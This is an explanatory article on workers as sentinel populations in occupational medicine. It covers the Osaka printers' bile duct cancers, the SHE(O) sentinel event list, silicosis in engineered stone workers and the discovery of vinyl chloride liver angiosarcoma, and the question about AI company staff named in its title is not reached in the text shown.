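# Exposed workers as sentinel populations in occupational medicine, and whether AI company staff could be one

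## Why does a new hazard often show first in workers?

People who make or handle a new substance are usually exposed to it before the public is, and in larger amounts. If it is harmful, the harm may appear in them while there is still time to protect others. A group whose exposure is early or heavy enough that harm in it can serve as a warning for others is called a *sentinel population*. Occupational medicine, which deals with illness that people get from their work, mainly aims to protect workers, but its findings have long benefited everyone else as well.

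Staff at a small printing company in Osaka, Japan, were such a group for years before anyone noticed. In one department they made proofs, the trial prints done before the main run, and cleaned off the ink with chlorinated solvents. Kubo, Takemura and colleagues (2017) report in *Occupational cholangiocarcinoma caused by exposure to 1,2‐dichloropropane and/or dichloromethane* that 18 of the roughly 111 people who worked there between 1981 and 2012 developed cholangiocarcinoma, a cancer of the bile ducts. They were between 25 and 48 years old, although this cancer mostly affects old people. All 18 had worked with the solvent 1,2-dichloropropane, and 12 of them had also worked with dichloromethane. Researchers have not managed to produce the cancer in laboratory animals with these solvents, so animal tests would probably not have revealed the danger. In 2014 the International Agency for Research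 on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified 1,2-dichloropropane in Group 1, "carcinogenic to humans".

The people living around the factory do not seem to have been affected. In *Investigation of Spatial Clustering of Biliary Tract Cancer Incidence in Osaka, Japan*, Ito, Nakaya and colleagues (2016) took the prefecture's cancer records for 2004 to 2007, left out three patients who had worked at the plant, and grouped the rest by how far they lived from it. No distance band, from under one kilometre to more than five, had a significant excess of cases. Four years is a short period for a slow disease, and Ito and colleagues could not say whether any solvent had escaped from the building, but the difference between residents and workers is still very large.

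### The basic terms

*Exposure* is contact with a possible cause of harm, measured by intensity and duration. For the Osaka printers, intensity was the concentration of solvent vapour in the air they breathed, which later estimates put between 100 and 670 parts per million (ppm) of 1,2-dichloropropane. The duration of exposure up to diagnosis was 6 to 16 years. *Dose* is the amount a person takes in. Nobody had measured the printers' dose, so investigators used concentration multiplied by time as a substitute, with 100 ppm for ten years counting as 1,000 ppm-years. The risk of cancer rose with this product, which is a good reason to blame the solvent rather than some other feature of the job.

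*Latency*, the time between first exposure and recognisable disease, was 7 to 20 years in the first eleven reported Osaka patients. A substance with a latency that long looks harmless to everyone, including the workers, for most of a decade.

To judge whether a group has too much of a disease, epidemiologists need to know the *background rate*, the frequency of the disease in people without the exposure. They express it as cases per *person-year*, where one person-year is one person observed for one year, so ten people followed for ten years contribute 100 person-years. Ito and colleagues give a rate of 7.24 cases of bile duct cancer per 100,000 person-years for Osaka prefecture. By the end of 2012 the printers had 17 cases in about 1,450 person-years of exposure, or roughly 1,170 per 100,000, which is about 160 times the prefecture's rate.

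Even a ratio of 160 is far too low, because the prefecture's cases are mostly elderly and the printers were young. Kubo and colleagues report a ratio of about 1,130 after adjusting for age. About 0.015 cases would be expected in a group like this, but there were 17.

A *cluster* is a set of cases in one place, group or period that is larger than seems likely by chance. In their search of the prefecture, Ito and colleagues found one small district with two male patients when the expected number for its population was 0.01, a ratio of nearly 200. In a search across 8.8 million people, chance alone would produce a result this striking about one time in five. Chance cannot explain the printers' 17 cases in this way.

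### Earlier, heavier, longer, and on a payroll

In a classic 1997 note, Philip Landrigan argued that because workers' exposures are intense and prolonged, they fall ill from toxic substances more often than the public does, sooner after a new compound comes into use, and more severely. Landrigan, a physician, had directed the surveillance division of NIOSH, the US institute that researches workplace hazards. His note accompanied a reprint of CDC's *Angiosarcoma of the Liver Among Polyvinyl Chloride Workers* (1974), which first tied the plastics ingredient vinyl chloride to a rare liver cancer.

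Several different mechanisms are at work in that argument, and a given workforce may have some of them and lack others.

The simplest reason is that workers are exposed to a compound in the factory before customers can buy it. If the latency is the same for everyone, workers first exposed five years before customers will show the disease about five years before them. The warning lasts only as long as this head start, so there is hardly any when a product goes on sale within months of its invention.

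Intense exposure also makes the harm frequent enough to show up in a small group. After the news from Osaka, researchers looked at printing workers in the Nordic countries. According to *Rare cancers of unknown etiology*, men in printing and related trades there had 2.34 times the expected rate of bile duct cancer inside the liver. That excess is real, but detecting it takes a very large number of people. If the Osaka printers' risk had risen only that much, the expected number of cases among them would have been 0.035 instead of 0.015, and nobody would have investigated.

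Workers are also often exposed for longer. A member of the public might use a solvent for an afternoon. Jochems, Vilahur and colleagues (2026), in *European Code Against Cancer, 5th edition*, point out that exposure at work can last an entire working life and often involves large groups and high concentrations at the same time. When harm depends on cumulative dose, the length of exposure matters as much as the concentration.

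The last advantage is that an employer keeps a list of workers' names, hiring dates and departments, from which an investigator can work out how many people could have fallen ill and how long each was at risk. Nobody has such a list for the buyers of a cleaning fluid. Workers also tend to share a doctor, a union or a canteen, so somebody is in a position to notice that several cases look alike. A plant physician made the connection for vinyl chloride, and workers themselves did so for DBCP, a pesticide that had left them sterile.

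The Osaka cluster shows that being able to count cases in a workforce doesn't mean anyone does. Eleven of the 18 patients were found through abnormal results at regular health examinations, and in some of them a liver enzyme had been rising for several years before the diagnosis. The examinations identified individual patients, but the first diagnosis was in November 1996 and the cluster became known only in 2012.

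### Which harms stand out

The US Office of Technology Assessment (1985), in *Health Hazard Identification*, named two conditions that make an occupational disease much easier to recognise: the work differs greatly from ordinary daily life, and the workers develop a distinctive or very rare disease. The first condition narrows the possible causes, because whatever made the workers ill is probably something that other people do not encounter. The second means that the background rate is close to zero, so even a handful of cases is more than expected. The Office's examples include "phossy jaw" in match workers who handled phosphorus, and "wrist drop" from lead poisoning.

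A workplace hazard is harder to recognise when it causes a common disease. If a smoker develops lung cancer, a substance at work may well have contributed, but the patient looks like any other, and often no examination can settle what caused the tumour. Asbestos caused both a rare and a common disease in the same group of workers. Mesothelioma, a tumour of the lining of the chest or abdomen, is so rare in other people that cases among asbestos workers immediately raised the question of whether their work was the cause. Asbestos also causes ordinary lung cancer. Reports linking asbestos with cancer began to appear in the 1930s, but because lung cancer is so common, its link with asbestos became firm only with a 1955 study by the epidemiologist Richard Doll.

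Early occupational medicine mostly identified harms that were easy to see. The encyclopaedia of occupational health published by the ILO, the United Nations agency for labour, traces the field to Bernardino Ramazzini, an Italian physician who in 1700 told doctors to add "What work does he do?" to the questions they asked about every patient. In 1775 the surgeon Percivall Pott described cancer of the scrotum in young London chimney sweeps and blamed soot lodged in the folds of the skin. He had no figures, but the link was convincing because the cancer's site was unusual, the patients were young, and boys climbed through hot flues naked or nearly so. In the early twentieth century, painters of luminous watch dials swallowed radium, which settles in bone, and some developed bone cancer. The link to work was harder to see in dye workers, because bladder cancer is not rare in other people. The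 ILO counts Case and Hosker's 1954 study of dye workers among those that began modern occupational epidemiology.

Such discoveries have since become harder to make. According to the ILO, most of the older ones were possible because exposures were high, workforces were large, and each job involved only a few substances, so a job title like "shoe worker" practically identified the exposure as benzene. In Western countries, exposures are now lower, exposed groups are smaller, and workers are exposed to mixtures of substances. Jochems and colleagues cite an estimate that 80% of workers are exposed to more than one cause of cancer during their working lives. Some heavy exposure has moved with its industries to poorer countries, where far fewer researchers are looking for hazards.

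### How many causes of cancer came to light this way?

People often answer this question by citing the number of known occupational carcinogens, which are causes of cancer that people are exposed to at work. The best-known count, in *Identifying occupational carcinogens* (Loomis, Guha and colleagues, 2018), is 47 as of 2017. A 2004 list had 28, and Richard Doll and Richard Peto listed 16 in 1981.

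Loomis and colleagues applied three criteria to the 120 entries then in IARC's Group 1. Each entry had to be a defined substance, a mixture or a type of radiation. The evidence from humans had to be "sufficient" in IARC's sense, meaning that several good studies had made chance and bias unlikely explanations. At least some of that evidence had to come from studies of exposed workers. Fifty-nine entries met both evidence criteria. Twelve of these were whole trades or processes, such as painting or aluminium production, which they counted separately, leaving 47. They excluded infections and medicines because IARC's volumes did not document exposure to them at work. They call the total a lower limit, and most substances in workplaces have never been evaluated.

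The rise from 28 to 47 is partly due to a change in how entries are counted. The 2004 list had a single entry for ionising radiation, whereas Loomis and colleagues list its forms separately, which accounts for ten of their 47 entries. If they had kept the single entry, the total would be 38.

More importantly, the count does not show that workers were the first to suffer these 47 harms. The third criterion requires only that the evidence come "entirely or in part" from workers, whether or not they were affected first. The list includes sunlight, second-hand tobacco smoke and outdoor air pollution, and for all three the original evaluation also drew on studies of the general public. *Occupational cancer in developed countries* (Blair, Marrett and Beane Freeman, 2011) states that about a third of definite or probable human carcinogens "were first investigated in the workplace", but the figures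 behind that statement are the shares of occupational exposures in IARC's lists up to 2003: 31% of the definite causes and 42% of the probable ones. These percentages are based on the same sort of count, so they do not show who was affected first either.

The individual stories support the historical claim better. Loomis and colleagues note that, tobacco smoking aside, most of the carcinogens recognised between the nineteenth century and the middle of the twentieth were found through observations like Pott's. It seems safe to say that many of the classic causes were first noticed in workers, but the proportion for the list as a whole is unknown.

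*SEOM-AEEMT consensus on occupational cancer and cancer-associated disability*, a Spanish document recent enough to cite a 2024 decree, still gives the figure of 47, together with the 12 trades and processes. Jochems and colleagues review what IARC has decided since 2014 but give no new total. Some of the newer entries would not change the count, such as firefighting, which is an occupation, and the industrial chemical PFOA, which reached Group 1 with only limited evidence from humans. Acrylonitrile, a raw material for plastics and synthetic fibres, would probably qualify, since the evidence that it causes lung cancer is now sufficient. Group 1 as a whole, which covers every sort of cause, has grown to 135 entries, according to *Establishing environmental causes of childhood cancer* (Pasqual, Kunzmann and colleagues, 2026).

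### What does not carry over to the public

Illness in workers shows what a substance can do at a workplace dose. The risk to the public depends on how much of the substance reaches them, and researchers regularly use findings in workers to estimate the risk at the lower levels found outside. That estimate may be very small, as it was for the residents around the Osaka factory.

Inferring from a healthy workforce that an exposure is safe for everyone is much riskier. Even if workers have handled a substance for twenty years and are well, the same level could harm other people. Workers have to be fit enough to do their jobs (epidemiologists call the resulting distortion the healthy worker effect), so the seriously ill are largely missing from a workforce, as are children and most old people. Studies of workers have covered an even narrower group. Blair and colleagues reviewed two and a half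 years of one leading American journal and found 31 papers on cancer, of which 24 included white men, 12 included women and 3 included minorities.

These gaps matter because people vary considerably in how they activate or break down harmful substances, partly by inheritance. The ILO's account suggests that these differences may matter most at low exposures, which are the ones the public has. Children differ even more. Pasqual and colleagues give three reasons: small children put their hands in their mouths and so may take in more, their bodies are still developing, and they have more years ahead in which a slow-developing disease can appear.

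A hazard may also cause a different disease in children than in adults. In 2025 IARC classified automotive gasoline as a cause of bladder cancer and of one type of leukaemia in adults. Limited evidence so far suggests that it may cause another type of leukaemia in children, and part of that evidence comes from families who lived within 150 metres of a filling station. Some hazards also reach people by a route that no job involves. Doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to pregnant women. Its danger showed in their daughters, who had been exposed before birth. As young women, some of them developed a cancer of the vagina and cervix that is extremely rare at that age.

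## What is a sentinel health event?

A *sentinel health event* is a preventable illness, disability or death that justifies asking why it happened even if there is only one case. NIOSH's *Occupational Sentinel Health Events SHE(O)*, a short history of the method, gives the example of polio. A vaccine prevents polio, so there should be no cases, and a single one is enough to show that immunisation has failed somewhere. With the Osaka printers, by contrast, investigators had to count the cancers and compare them with a background rate before they could say that something was wrong.

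### From maternal deaths to a list

In the early 1930s, doctors in New York City investigated every death of a woman from pregnancy or childbirth, and a group of obstetricians reviewed the facts of each case. Maternal mortality in the city then fell rapidly. Mullan and Murthy (1991), in *Occupational Sentinel Health Events*, credit the reviews with the fall. That is probably too generous, since later that decade doctors began using sulphonamide drugs to treat infections after childbirth. A similar review of infant deaths in Massachusetts in 1967 and 1968 concluded that medical care could have prevented about a third of them.

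In 1976 David Rutstein of Harvard Medical School and five colleagues extended this approach to patients of every age to measure the quality of medical care. According to NIOSH's abstract of their paper, they listed conditions for which a single case would justify asking "Why did it happen?" They distinguished these from conditions for which only a marked rise in the rate would reflect on the quality of care.

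The formal definition of a sentinel health event was "a preventable disease, disability, or untimely death" that serves as a warning that preventive or therapeutic medical care may need to improve. *Sentinel Health Events (Occupational)* (Rutstein, Mullan and colleagues, 1984) gives three reasons for putting a condition on the single-case list. A practising doctor could recognise it fairly easily. The illness, disability or early death was unnecessary, meaning that someone could have prevented or managed it. A single case also justified asking why it had happened and searching carefully for causes that could be corrected.

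Their paper, first published in 1983, adapted the idea to work. A *sentinel health event (occupational)*, or SHE(O), is a work-related "unnecessary disease, disability, or untimely death" that may prompt studies in epidemiology or industrial hygiene, or serve as a warning that a workplace needs different materials, engineering controls such as ventilation, personal protection or medical care. Industrial hygiene is the measurement and control of hazards at work.

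Under this definition, a SHE(O) could lead to the discovery of a new hazard or reveal that an employer is not controlling a known one. The published list of SHE(O)s is much better suited to detecting poor control than new hazards because of its criteria for including diseases.

### Other uses of the word

Unlike a sentinel population, which is a group of people, a sentinel health event is one person's illness or death, and it can happen in a trade that nobody is monitoring.

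In infectious disease surveillance, a sentinel clinic is one that health authorities have chosen to report all its cases of a disease such as influenza, so that they can follow the trend without collecting reports from every doctor. NIOSH's SENSOR programme combined this approach with the idea of sentinel health events by having health care providers report selected SHE(O)s.

Hospitals use "sentinel event" in a narrower sense. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, defines it as an event in a patient's care that causes death or serious harm, such as an operation on the wrong part of the body. Rutstein's 1976 concept also covers harm from care that was never given, such as polio in an unvaccinated child.

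### How the occupational list works

Rutstein and colleagues searched the medical literature for conditions with documentation of the substance that causes the disease, the industries where people are exposed to it, and the occupations involved. Each condition also needed a code in the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals and registries use to record diagnoses as numbers. A panel of consultants reviewed the candidates, and 50 conditions made the list. Some that did not yet meet the criteria went on a holding list for later review. The main list leaves out most accidents, whose connection with work is obvious.

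These are six of the 50 entries, with some of the causes and occupations shortened:

| Condition | ICD-9 code | Cause | Industry or occupation | Work history needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicosis | 502 | Silica | Quarrying, sandblasting, mining, metal and ceramic industries | No |
| Mesothelioma | 158, 163 | Asbestos | Industries that make or use asbestos | No |
| Angiosarcoma of the liver | 155 | Vinyl chloride, arsenical pesticides | Plastics manufacture, wine growing | No |
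| Lung cancer | 162 | Asbestos, coke oven emissions, chromates and others | Asbestos industries, work on top of coke ovens, chromium production and others | Yes |
| Bladder cancer | 188 | Benzidine and related chemicals | Rubber and dye work | Yes |
| Tuberculosis of the lungs | 011 | The tuberculosis bacterium | Medical and laboratory work | Yes |

A doctor can look up a patient's trade to see which diseases it may cause, or a substance such as benzene to see which conditions it is known to cause. Each entry also shows whether prevention, treatment or both could have averted the harm. For tuberculosis, only prevention can avert the disease, but either prevention or treatment can avert disability and death.

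The last column of the table is the most important for surveillance. Some diseases are occupational by nature. The pneumoconioses (lung diseases caused by dust, such as silicosis and asbestosis) hardly ever occur in people who have not breathed the dust at work. Other diseases may or may not come from work, and the list marks these with "(O)". Most lung cancer comes from smoking, so a case counts as a SHE(O) only if the patient's work history includes a likely exposure.

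### One death certificate, step by step

Suppose a man dies of lung cancer at 66, after a career working on top of the coke ovens at a steelworks. A doctor enters the cause of death on the certificate, and the man's family supplies his usual occupation. At the state registry, a coder records the lung cancer as 162 and, if the state codes jobs, also assigns numbers to his occupation and industry.

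A computer then compares the disease code with the list. Code 162 is listed with an "(O)", so the computer also checks the man's job against the occupations listed for lung cancer, which include coke oven work. The registry forwards the certificate to the state's occupational safety officials or to an epidemiologist, who decides whether to follow it up. Follow-up means finding out which plant he worked at, whether people still do the same job there, and whether the emissions are under control.

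A computer screening death certificates would identify a silicosis death from the disease code alone, but it would miss a lung cancer death if the space for the person's job were blank.

Even a match proves little about this man. The certificate doesn't include his smoking history, so the officials have only a possible link between his job and his cancer, and a reason to look at the plant.

### What the records leave out

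Rutstein and colleagues cite a survey in which only 12 of the 50 states routinely coded industry or occupation on all death certificates. Mullan and Murthy count four states in 1983 and 30 more by the time they wrote. The two counts may use different standards, but by either one, most states in 1983 could search death certificates only for diseases that are occupational by nature.

That kind of search can still be worthwhile. In New Jersey, investigators searched hospital discharge records for silicosis and asbestosis, which can be linked to work without a job code. Mullan and Murthy report that the search led investigators to several workplaces with major deficiencies in protection and to more workers with silicosis.

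When a death certificate does give an occupation, the entry may be wrong or unhelpful. *Occupation recorded on certificates of death compared with self-report* (Bidulescu, Rose and colleagues, 2007) points out that relatives or other proxies supply it, which raises doubts about its validity. The certificate also names only the last or usual occupation, so a man who sprayed asbestos for five years and then drove a bus for thirty will probably be recorded as a bus driver.

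The diagnosis may also be vague. New Hampshire's health department searched death certificates for mesothelioma and the dust diseases because these are SHE(O)s. CDC's account of the study mentions another 218 certificates that listed pulmonary or interstitial fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that has many possible causes. Thirty-nine of those people had worked in trades such as construction and shipbuilding, where past exposure to silica or asbestos was highly probable. Some may well have had a dust disease that no doctor had identified.

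Latency is harder to address than missing data, because better records don't shorten it. Rutstein and colleagues use mesothelioma as their example. By the time someone develops it, the workplace where the exposure happened may have changed completely, so the case may do little to protect current workers.

All of this depends on a doctor making the right diagnosis. Rutstein and colleagues describe a test of 67 physicians enrolled in a week-long course on lung pathology, more than half of them certified pathologists. Only six recognised a straightforward slide of asbestosis, whereas 75 to 80% solved the "mystery" cases unrelated to work. Medical schools spent very little time on occupational disease, and their teaching on how to take a medical history barely mentioned asking about the patient's job. Eight years later Mullan and Murthy found the teaching still inadequate and repeated Ramazzini's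 advice to ask about the patient's trade. They added that poor reporting creates a false sense of security, since a state that receives no reports of occupational disease seems to have none.

### Why a new hazard has to wait

Mullan and Murthy also tightened the rules for inclusion when they updated the list in 1991. An epidemiological study now needed appropriate controls, and a case report needed a second one from a similar industry and occupation. Studies of lung cancer had to account for smoking, and findings from death certificates needed confirmation by a more rigorous method.

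They reviewed 314 articles, included 106 and put 85 "on hold" until other studies confirmed them. The list grew from 50 conditions to 64. Eleven of the 14 added entries were new conditions, and seven of these were infections, such as HIV in health care workers and "fish-fancier's finger", a skin infection caught from aquariums. The other three seem to come from splitting one allergic lung disease into four. They also had to adapt some of the codes, because the ICD began as a classification of causes of death and had no adequate entry for disabling but nonfatal conditions like carpal tunnel syndrome.

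One reason for putting an article on hold was that it was a single report of cases from one workplace, yet new occupational diseases are often discovered through such reports. A report on the Osaka printers alone would have gone on hold, however extreme the excess of cancers. So would the first report of liver cancers among vinyl chloride workers, which came from a single plant. Vinyl chloride was on the list by 1983 only because researchers had established the danger by other means during the previous decade.

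The rule makes sense for a reference list, because doctors who look up a disease need to know which causes are well established, and small clusters often arise by chance. But people who search a registry only for the diseases and jobs on the list cannot find a combination that nobody has documented. ICD-9 code 155 includes both angiosarcoma of the liver and bile duct cancer inside the liver, but Mullan and Murthy listed only angiosarcoma under it. An official who came across a young printer's bile duct cancer under that code in the 1990s would have found no reason in the list to pursue it.

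Harrison and Muzaffar revisited the list in *Sentinel Health Event (Occupational)* (2017). Despite its revisions, the list is mainly used to find places where someone has failed to prevent a hazard that doctors already understand.

### An old disease in a new trade

A known disease can provide new information when it appears in a group not previously associated with it. Silicosis is an incurable scarring of the lungs caused by breathing fine silica dust. Doctors have long known it in miners and sandblasters. Since about 2010, they have also found it in people who cut kitchen countertops from engineered stone, a mixture of crushed quartz and resin that shops usually sell as "quartz". Engineered stone typically contains more than 90% crystalline silica, compared with less than 45% in granite.

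California's first known case shows how the method works and how slow it can be. *Severe Silicosis in Engineered Stone Fabrication Workers*, by Rose, Heinzerling and colleagues, describes a man who began work at a countertop company in 2004. In 2009 state inspectors measured silica there at up to 22 times the legal limit. He developed symptoms in 2012, and a scan showed silicosis. He died in 2018, aged 38. The state health department did not learn of him until January 2019, when it searched hospital discharge records for the silicosis code.

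The 1983 list does not include countertop work among the trades for silicosis, but silicosis is occupational by nature, so the diagnosis code alone was enough to identify his case as a sentinel event. If the dust had caused only lung cancer, a computer checking his job against the list would have found no match.

As Rutstein had intended, the single case led the department to investigate the company, where it found two more former workers with silicosis, one of whom had also died. It then screened the 43 current employees and found five more cases, according to Heinzerling, Flattery and colleagues (2026), in *Silicosis among Workers Fabricating Engineered Stone (“Quartz”) Countertops in California*. In Colorado, a lung specialist who usually saw two cases of silicosis a year noticed an increase, reviewed her records and found seven in 19 months, all in stone workers. OSHA, the US agency that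 sets and enforces workplace limits, was notified of them as "occupational sentinel health events".

The California Department of Public Health's *Silicosis Becomes a Reportable Disease in California* (November 2025) put the state's total at 432 silicosis cases, 48 lung transplants and 25 deaths. Heinzerling and colleagues report that the total had reached 592 cases, 65 transplants and 31 deaths by the end of June 2026. Half of the patients with a known age at diagnosis were 46 or younger. Some of the increase probably reflects better reporting, because California began requiring doctors to report silicosis only in June 2025.

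The true number is almost certainly higher. Doctors often mistake silicosis for tuberculosis, pneumonia or sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease), and Heinzerling and colleagues are still urging them to ask patients about their work. Sentinel cases show that a hazard exists, but not what share of the workforce is ill. Finding that out requires examining workers who have not seen a doctor. Queensland, Australia, began doing so in 2018, and early results showed silicosis in 98 of 799 workers, or 12%. After the state offered screening to all current and former countertop workers, the figure was over 25%.

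Warnings have also spread slowly between countries. According to *Silicosis history*, a 2012 series of patients from Israel defined the disease in this trade. Canada had no published series until October 2026, when *Silicosis Among Engineered Stone Workers in Ontario, Canada* (Abdelsayad, Lau and Tarlo) described 20 patients.

California tightened its silica rules in 2023, but in 2024 the state inspected only 85 of its more than 1,300 countertop shops, and 95% of the inspected shops were breaking safety regulations. Australia banned engineered stone the same year. In May 2026 California's workplace standards board granted a petition to prohibit work on engineered stone with more than 1% crystalline silica, and told the state's safety agency to begin emergency rulemaking. The state was still moving towards a ban in October, according to WFDD's *California moves to ban artificial quartz as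 worker deaths mount* (2026).

*Silicosis history* notes that cutting engineered stone also releases styrene from the resin and metals such as cobalt and titanium. If this mixture causes a disease that nobody has yet linked to stone cutting, a search for the silicosis code will not find it.

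## How did four liver cancers at one plant reveal the danger of vinyl chloride?

Two company doctors discovered that vinyl chloride causes cancer in people when they noticed that several men from one department had died of the same very rare tumour.

Manufacturers join molecules of vinyl chloride, a gas, into long chains to make polyvinyl chloride (PVC), the plastic used for pipes, flooring and cable insulation. This reaction is called polymerisation. B.F. Goodrich carried it out at a plant in Louisville, Kentucky. CDC says the work began there in 1938, while *Hepatic Disease Among Workers at a Vinyl Chloride Polymerization Plant* (Falk, Creech and colleagues, 1974) gives 1942. By 1973 about 270 people there worked in polymerisation, and some 850 others made synthetic rubber or did other jobs.

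### The men who cleaned the reactors

The reaction took place in large closed vats called reactors. Each batch left a crust of plastic on the walls, and until the late 1960s a worker climbed inside to chip it off. Fresh air had replaced most of the gas by then, but the porous crust released more vinyl chloride as he broke it. Pittsburgh Union Progress' *Greed and deceit define the history of vinyl chloride* (2025) describes Bernard Skaggs, who started at the plant in 1955 and used a hammer and chisel to remove what the men called "kettle crud." Some cleaners passed out in the vats. Their bosses told them the gas was no problem unless there was enough of it to make them pass out.

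The exposure limit at the time was 500 ppm. *Worker Exposure to Vinyl Chloride in Vinyl Chloride and Polyvinyl Chloride Production* (Jones, 1977) cites measurements of 50 to 100 ppm during cleaning, with peaks of 600 to 1,000 ppm near the worker's hands. Some exposures must have been far higher, because these men had lost consciousness, and Jones cites an estimate that even the mildest signs of intoxication require prolonged breathing of more than 6,000 ppm. Smell gave the men little warning, because people can't detect the gas below about 4,000 ppm.

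Nearly everyone in the department began as a "chemical helper", whose main job was cleaning reactors, and later moved up to cleaner work. Workers were therefore most heavily exposed at the start of their careers, and a man who fell ill might not have been inside a reactor for many years.

### Four deaths and a work history

Liver angiosarcoma is a cancer of the cells lining the organ's small blood vessels. The first patient in CDC's 1974 report was 43 when he developed a mass in his upper abdomen in August 1967. Surgeons found the tumour the next month, and he died in January 1968. The second was 36 when he began to bleed from the gut in January 1970. Doctors diagnosed the cancer that May, and he died in September 1971.

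In the other two men, doctors recognised the tumour only at autopsy. One had first bled in January 1964. A biopsy showed cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver, as did further biopsies in 1970 and 1972. He died in March 1973. The last man fell ill in July 1973 with weight loss and jaundice, and two biopsies seemed to show severe cirrhosis. He died on 19 December. None of the four had a history of prolonged drinking, and none had encountered arsenic or thorium dioxide, the two substances doctors already knew could cause this tumour. They had worked with PVC for 14 to 27 years before becoming ill.

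John Creech, the plant physician, and Maurice Johnson, the corporate medical director, reviewed the patients' work histories and realised that all had worked in the same department. At first the doctors had only three cases. Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* lists the deaths of 1971 and 1973 and says that Creech told the company's management and then NIOSH. University of Louisville's *UofL experts at the forefront of vinyl chloride health issues research* (2024) instead credits surgeons in the city with noticing the cluster. NIOSH received the report on 22 January 1974, 34 days after the last man died. CDC's account of 9 February added the fourth case, the man who had died in 1968.

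NIOSH sent investigators to the plant within two days. By the end of the month it had recommended precautions for every plant in the country that polymerised vinyl chloride.

### How unlikely were four cases?

About 25 people a year developed this cancer in the United States, which had a population of roughly 210 million, so the background rate was 0.12 cases per million person-years. The Louisville department had about 270 workers, and a little over six years passed between the first diagnosis and the last, which gives about 1,700 person-years. At the background rate, 0.0002 cases would be expected in that time, so the four that occurred were 20,000 times the expected number.

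That denominator is too small, though. It leaves out people who had worked in the department and left, and it counts time only from the first diagnosis, a starting point nobody would have chosen in advance. In *Neoplastic Risk Among Workers Exposed to Vinyl Chloride*, Waxweiler, Stringer and colleagues traced a larger group of 1,294 people with at least five years of exposure at four plants, including Louisville. From the tenth year after first exposure to the end of 1973, the group had 12,720 person-years. Even if we assign all of that time to Louisville and ignore any cases at the other three plants, the expected number of cases is only 0.0015.

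The national rate is also too low a baseline for these workers, since it includes women and children. Falk and Waxweiler's search of death certificates, reported in *Epidemiological Studies of Vinyl Chloride Health Effects in the United States*, found that men in their thirties, forties and fifties accounted for 25 of the 68 deaths from this tumour. They made up about a sixth of the population, so their rate was about 2.3 times the average. Finally, if doctors elsewhere were missing nine cases out of ten, the rate would be another ten times higher.

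When the expected number, λ, is this small, the chance of four or more cases is about λ⁴/24.

| Assumption | Person-years | Expected cases | Chance of four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 workers for just over six years | 1,700 | 0.0002 | 1 in 15 quadrillion |
| All the person-years from four plants | 12,720 | 0.0015 | 1 in 5 trillion |
| The same, at the rate for middle-aged men | 12,720 | 0.0035 | 1 in 160 billion |
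| The same, if doctors elsewhere missed 90% of cases | 12,720 | 0.035 | 1 in 17 million |

The exact figures mean little, but chance is an implausible explanation with any reasonable denominator. Heath, Falk and Creech counted 13 cases at four American plants and estimated at least a 400-fold excess in the industry's workforce (*Characteristics of cases of angiosarcoma of the liver among vinyl chloride workers*, 1975).

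The discovery depended on pathologists identifying the exact tumour. When Waxweiler and colleagues counted deaths from all cancers of the liver and bile ducts together, they found 7 where they expected 0.6, about twelve times as many. They found 35 deaths from all cancers where they expected 23.5, and 136 deaths from all causes where they expected 126. Nobody inside a plant would have noticed that last difference. An industry-commissioned study that included many recently hired workers found that the workers it covered died at only 75% of the expected rate. If the hospitals had not carried out autopsies on the two men with "cirrhosis", Creech and Johnson would have known of only two cancers, diagnosed almost three years apart.

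National statistics did not show the danger either. Falk and Waxweiler found no rise in the tumour between 1966 and 1973, and only two of the 68 death certificates recorded a job in a PVC or plastics plant.

### The search for more cases

Henry Falk, a CDC investigator, searched the plant's records with Creech, Johnson and others. They found a fifth angiosarcoma, diagnosed at autopsy in April 1964, and four men with noncancerous liver disease, mainly scarring.

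Goodrich also screened all current employees at the site, roughly 1,100 people, including those who did not work with PVC. The screening found two more angiosarcomas, both in PVC workers. One man had no symptoms, while the other had felt tired and had chest pain. The second man's blood tests were only slightly abnormal, but surgeons could not remove his tumour.

These blood tests were a poor way to find the disease early. At a Pennsylvania site with a PVC plant and a tyre factory, Falk and Waxweiler compared about 130 PVC workers with a similar number of tyre workers and found no significant difference in any of six liver tests. They warned that such tests often miss liver scarring. Doctors hoped that the scarring was an early stage of the cancer and that removing a worker from exposure would stop it progressing. More than twenty years later, *Vinyl Chloride and Polyvinyl Chloride* (Falk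 and Steenland, 1998) reported that nobody had established how far the scarring could be reversed.

The search showed much more clearly where the danger lay. Falk and colleagues added up the time that the eleven patients (seven with cancer, four without) had spent in each building. The patients had worked a total of 187 years in the four main polymerisation buildings, which employed 160 people in 1973, and 21 years in the rest of the site, which had about 950 employees. The cases had no single building or product in common that might have suggested a different cause.

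Ten of the eleven had worked as chemical helpers, but so had almost everyone, so the time they spent in that job is more informative. The six who had been helpers for at least 20 months were diagnosed after an average of 15.1 years at the plant, compared with 23.5 years for the five with nine months or less. Eleven patients are too few to be sure, but this difference is what one would expect if heavier exposure brought the disease on sooner.

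A search that starts from current employees misses those who have left. *NIOSH Testimony by J. K. Wagoner, August 21, 1974* describes a man whose only known exposure was a few years at a Goodrich PVC plant in the early 1950s. He left in 1954, spent most of his remaining years in the military, and died of angiosarcoma in 1969, aged 41. His case also suggested that stopping exposure does not necessarily stop the cancer.

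By August 1974 Wagoner knew of 21 cases among polymerisation workers, 14 of them American. The earliest of these patients had died in 1961. Medical World News (1974) reported that the search of other companies' records had found three deaths at Goodyear's plant in Niagara Falls, so someone might have seen a pattern there as well as in Louisville. Falk later reported cases at five of the eight American PVC plants opened before 1950.

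### What the earlier signs had meant

Vinyl chloride had been visibly injuring workers for years. Skaggs's hands swelled within a year after he started work, and in 1959 an X-ray showed that the bones at his fingertips were dissolving. This condition, acro-osteolysis, had hardly ever been seen before. Creech found four cases at Louisville in 1964, and in 1967 Goodrich researchers described 31 in the company. A study of 5,011 American workers, published in 1971, found 25 definite cases, all in workers who had cleaned reactors.

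The bone disease showed that reactor cleaners were absorbing enough vinyl chloride to injure them, and it could appear within a year or two, compared with twenty for the cancer. It was not an early stage of the cancer, since none of Falk's eleven patients had a history of it. Companies replaced most of the hand cleaning with high-pressure water hoses to protect the men's fingers, and this probably prevented some cancers as well. But the legal limit stayed at 500 ppm, although toxicologists at Dow Chemical had recommended 50 ppm in 1961 after finding liver changes in animals at 100 ppm.

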